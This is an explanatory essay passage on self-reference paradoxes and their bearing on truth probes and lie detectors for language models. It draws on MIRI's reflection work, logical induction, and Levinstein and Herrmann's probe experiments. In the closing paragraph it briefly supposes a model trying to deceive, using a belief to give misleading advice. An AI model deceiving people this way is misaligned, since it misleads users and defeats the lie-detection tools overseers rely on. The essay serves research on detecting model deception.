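Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed that a reasoner should assign such sentences a probability instead of calling them true or false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), by Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues, argues that although a language cannot contain its own truth predicate, it can contain a function that gives the probabilities of its own sentences. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post about the result, considers the statement "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The statement is true if you assign it 29 per cent and false if you assign it 30 per cent.

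The proposed reasoner gives the statement a probability of almost exactly 30 per cent and remains unsure whether that probability is above or below 30 per cent. It can know its own probabilities to any desired precision, but never exactly. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that a consistent set of probabilities exists, but doesn't give a way to compute it.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, later proved a similar result for an idealised reasoner that improves its probabilities day by day. The probability of each sentence is the price of a bet that pays 1 if the sentence is true. The reasoner must set prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

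Suppose a new sentence each day states that its own price that day is below 0.5. If the price is 0.2, the sentence is true and a buyer gains 0.8. If the price is 0.7, the sentence is false and a seller gains 0.7. A trading strategy could exploit such prices if they kept recurring, so the price must converge to 0.5. The opportunity disappears close to 0.5 because strategies can only shift gradually from buying to selling as the price changes.

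*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) illustrates the problem with a friend who has a brain scanner and asks how likely you think a certain claim is. The claim is that tomorrow you will give that very claim a probability below 80 per cent. Being confident in either answer would make that answer wrong, so your probability should settle near 80 per cent.

These reasoners stay coherent by not giving a firm answer. The price on any given day is a definite number, so the sentence about it is either true or false, and anyone who turns the price into a verdict with a cut-off of 0.5 will still be wrong. The guarantee holds only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long convergence takes, and ordinary probe training does not provide it.

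### Truth-value gaps and a third label

Another response is to deny that the liar is either true or false, as Kripke's theory allows. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) explains that this diagnosis cannot be expressed within a theory of this kind. If the theory contained a true sentence stating that the liar is not true, the liar would also be true, because that is exactly what it states. Logicians call the return of the paradox in a new form "revenge". MIRI adds that the languages of such theories have no predicate for "undefined" and set no limit on how many sentences are undefined.

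Truth-value gaps do not help a probe classify D, because D has a truth value. A third label, such as the "neither" class of the sAwMIL probe, does not help either. The table shows the actual truth value of two sentences for each verdict the probe could give.

| Probe's verdict | "The probe labels this sentence false" | "The probe does not label this sentence true" |
|---|---|---|
| True | False | False |
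| False | True | True |
| Neither | False | True |

The probe's verdict never matches the truth value. The second sentence is a probe's version of what van Fraassen called the "strengthened Liar" in 1968, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Liar Paradox*.

A probe avoids error if "neither" only means that it gives no answer, but it is then incomplete. When the probe gives no answer for the second sentence, that sentence is true, and the probe cannot label it as true. Giving no answer may still be the best policy for a lie detector, where a confident wrong answer can do more harm than no answer.

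Researchers could also exclude sentences about the probe. Tarski's own solution was similar, since he defined truth for one language in a richer one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this drastic because it also excludes harmless self-reference. It can be hard to tell which sentences to exclude. In the encyclopedia's example, someone writes "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true" without realising that they are in room 101. A filter that checks only the wording would miss a similar sentence about a probe. For statements about cities or medicines, however, the restriction makes almost no difference.

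### One wrong verdict is not a collapse

The argument shows that at least one sentence must get the wrong verdict, but not that anything unusual happens inside the network. D's representation could lie among those of other sentences about software and get a steady, confident score. The injectivity theorem still applies, so D's representation almost surely differs from that of every other prompt. Other true and false sentences can stay as separable as before. The closest of the three failures called "collapse" is that of a fixed readout, but here the readout can fail without any disturbance to the representations.

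The argument also doesn't imply that a probe must make errors on ordinary sentences. A probe could be right about every statement in an encyclopedia and still be wrong about D. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* draws a similar distinction for computer programs. No general method can determine whether every program eventually stops, but a reasoner can learn accurate beliefs about large classes of programs. Jansma regards truth probes as useful and argues only that they cannot be infallible. In the small test, the failure on "five times seven is thirty-five" matters more in practice than the failures on diagonal sentences.

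The argument also does not rule out a perfect probe for what a model believes. A model can have a false belief about D, and a probe can report that belief correctly. A lie detector has to detect when a model asserts something it does not believe, which it can do without determining whether the assertion is true. It is still difficult to show that a probe measures belief.

### Does a truth probe measure truth or belief?

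In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes on LLaMA 30b, an early Meta model. Probes trained on other subjects were 81 to 83 per cent accurate on scientific facts, depending on the layer, but only 37 to 41 per cent accurate on negated facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts to between 53 and 60 per cent.

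They argue that training on more negations would not solve the whole problem. A probe learns to predict its labels, and researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled. Among those statements, truth coincides with other properties, such as being accepted by scientists or appearing in textbooks. Researchers can add negations to separate truth from "true and contains no negation". But to separate truth from scientific consensus, they would need statements on which the consensus is wrong, and they seldom know which those are.

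Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labels with contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe to give a statement and its negation scores that add up to 1 and are far apart. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, the probes met these conditions almost perfectly but were between 50 and 57 per cent accurate. At the last layer, statements without a negation scored 0.97 on average and negated ones 0.04, so the probe had mostly learned to detect negation.

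Even if this fault were corrected, consistency would not identify truth. A probe that detects common belief might give "Bats are blind" a score of 1 and "Bats are not blind" a score of 0. These scores are consistent because they add up to 1, but both are wrong.

Levinstein and Herrmann also object to treating a probe's scores as the model's degrees of belief. They imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. This person can forecast prices well by reversing the uncle's advice, but the forecasts are not the uncle's opinions. Similarly, a probe may extract accurate information that the model does not use as a belief.

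Experiments can partly test these objections. Researchers can test the third with interventions like those of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad. On the poor results with negation, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a probe may fail on new subjects even if a general truth direction exists, because training did not find it. It also argues that good transfer does not rule out directions specific to one subject. However, *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that preceding sentences often changed probes' scores even when those sentences should not have affected the truth of the statement.

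Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, answer their own objections with four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it gives consistent results when someone rephrases, negates or combines statements.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across subjects.
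- Use: the model relies on it to decide what to write.

None of these standards requires a probe to classify D correctly. The standards complement one another, since a probe that tracks common belief could pass on coherence but would fail on accuracy wherever researchers know that a common belief is false. Use is the hardest standard to test because researchers also need to know the model's aim. If they shift the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, a model that gives honest advice should stop recommending an umbrella in the rain, but a model trying to deceive would use the same belief to give different advice.
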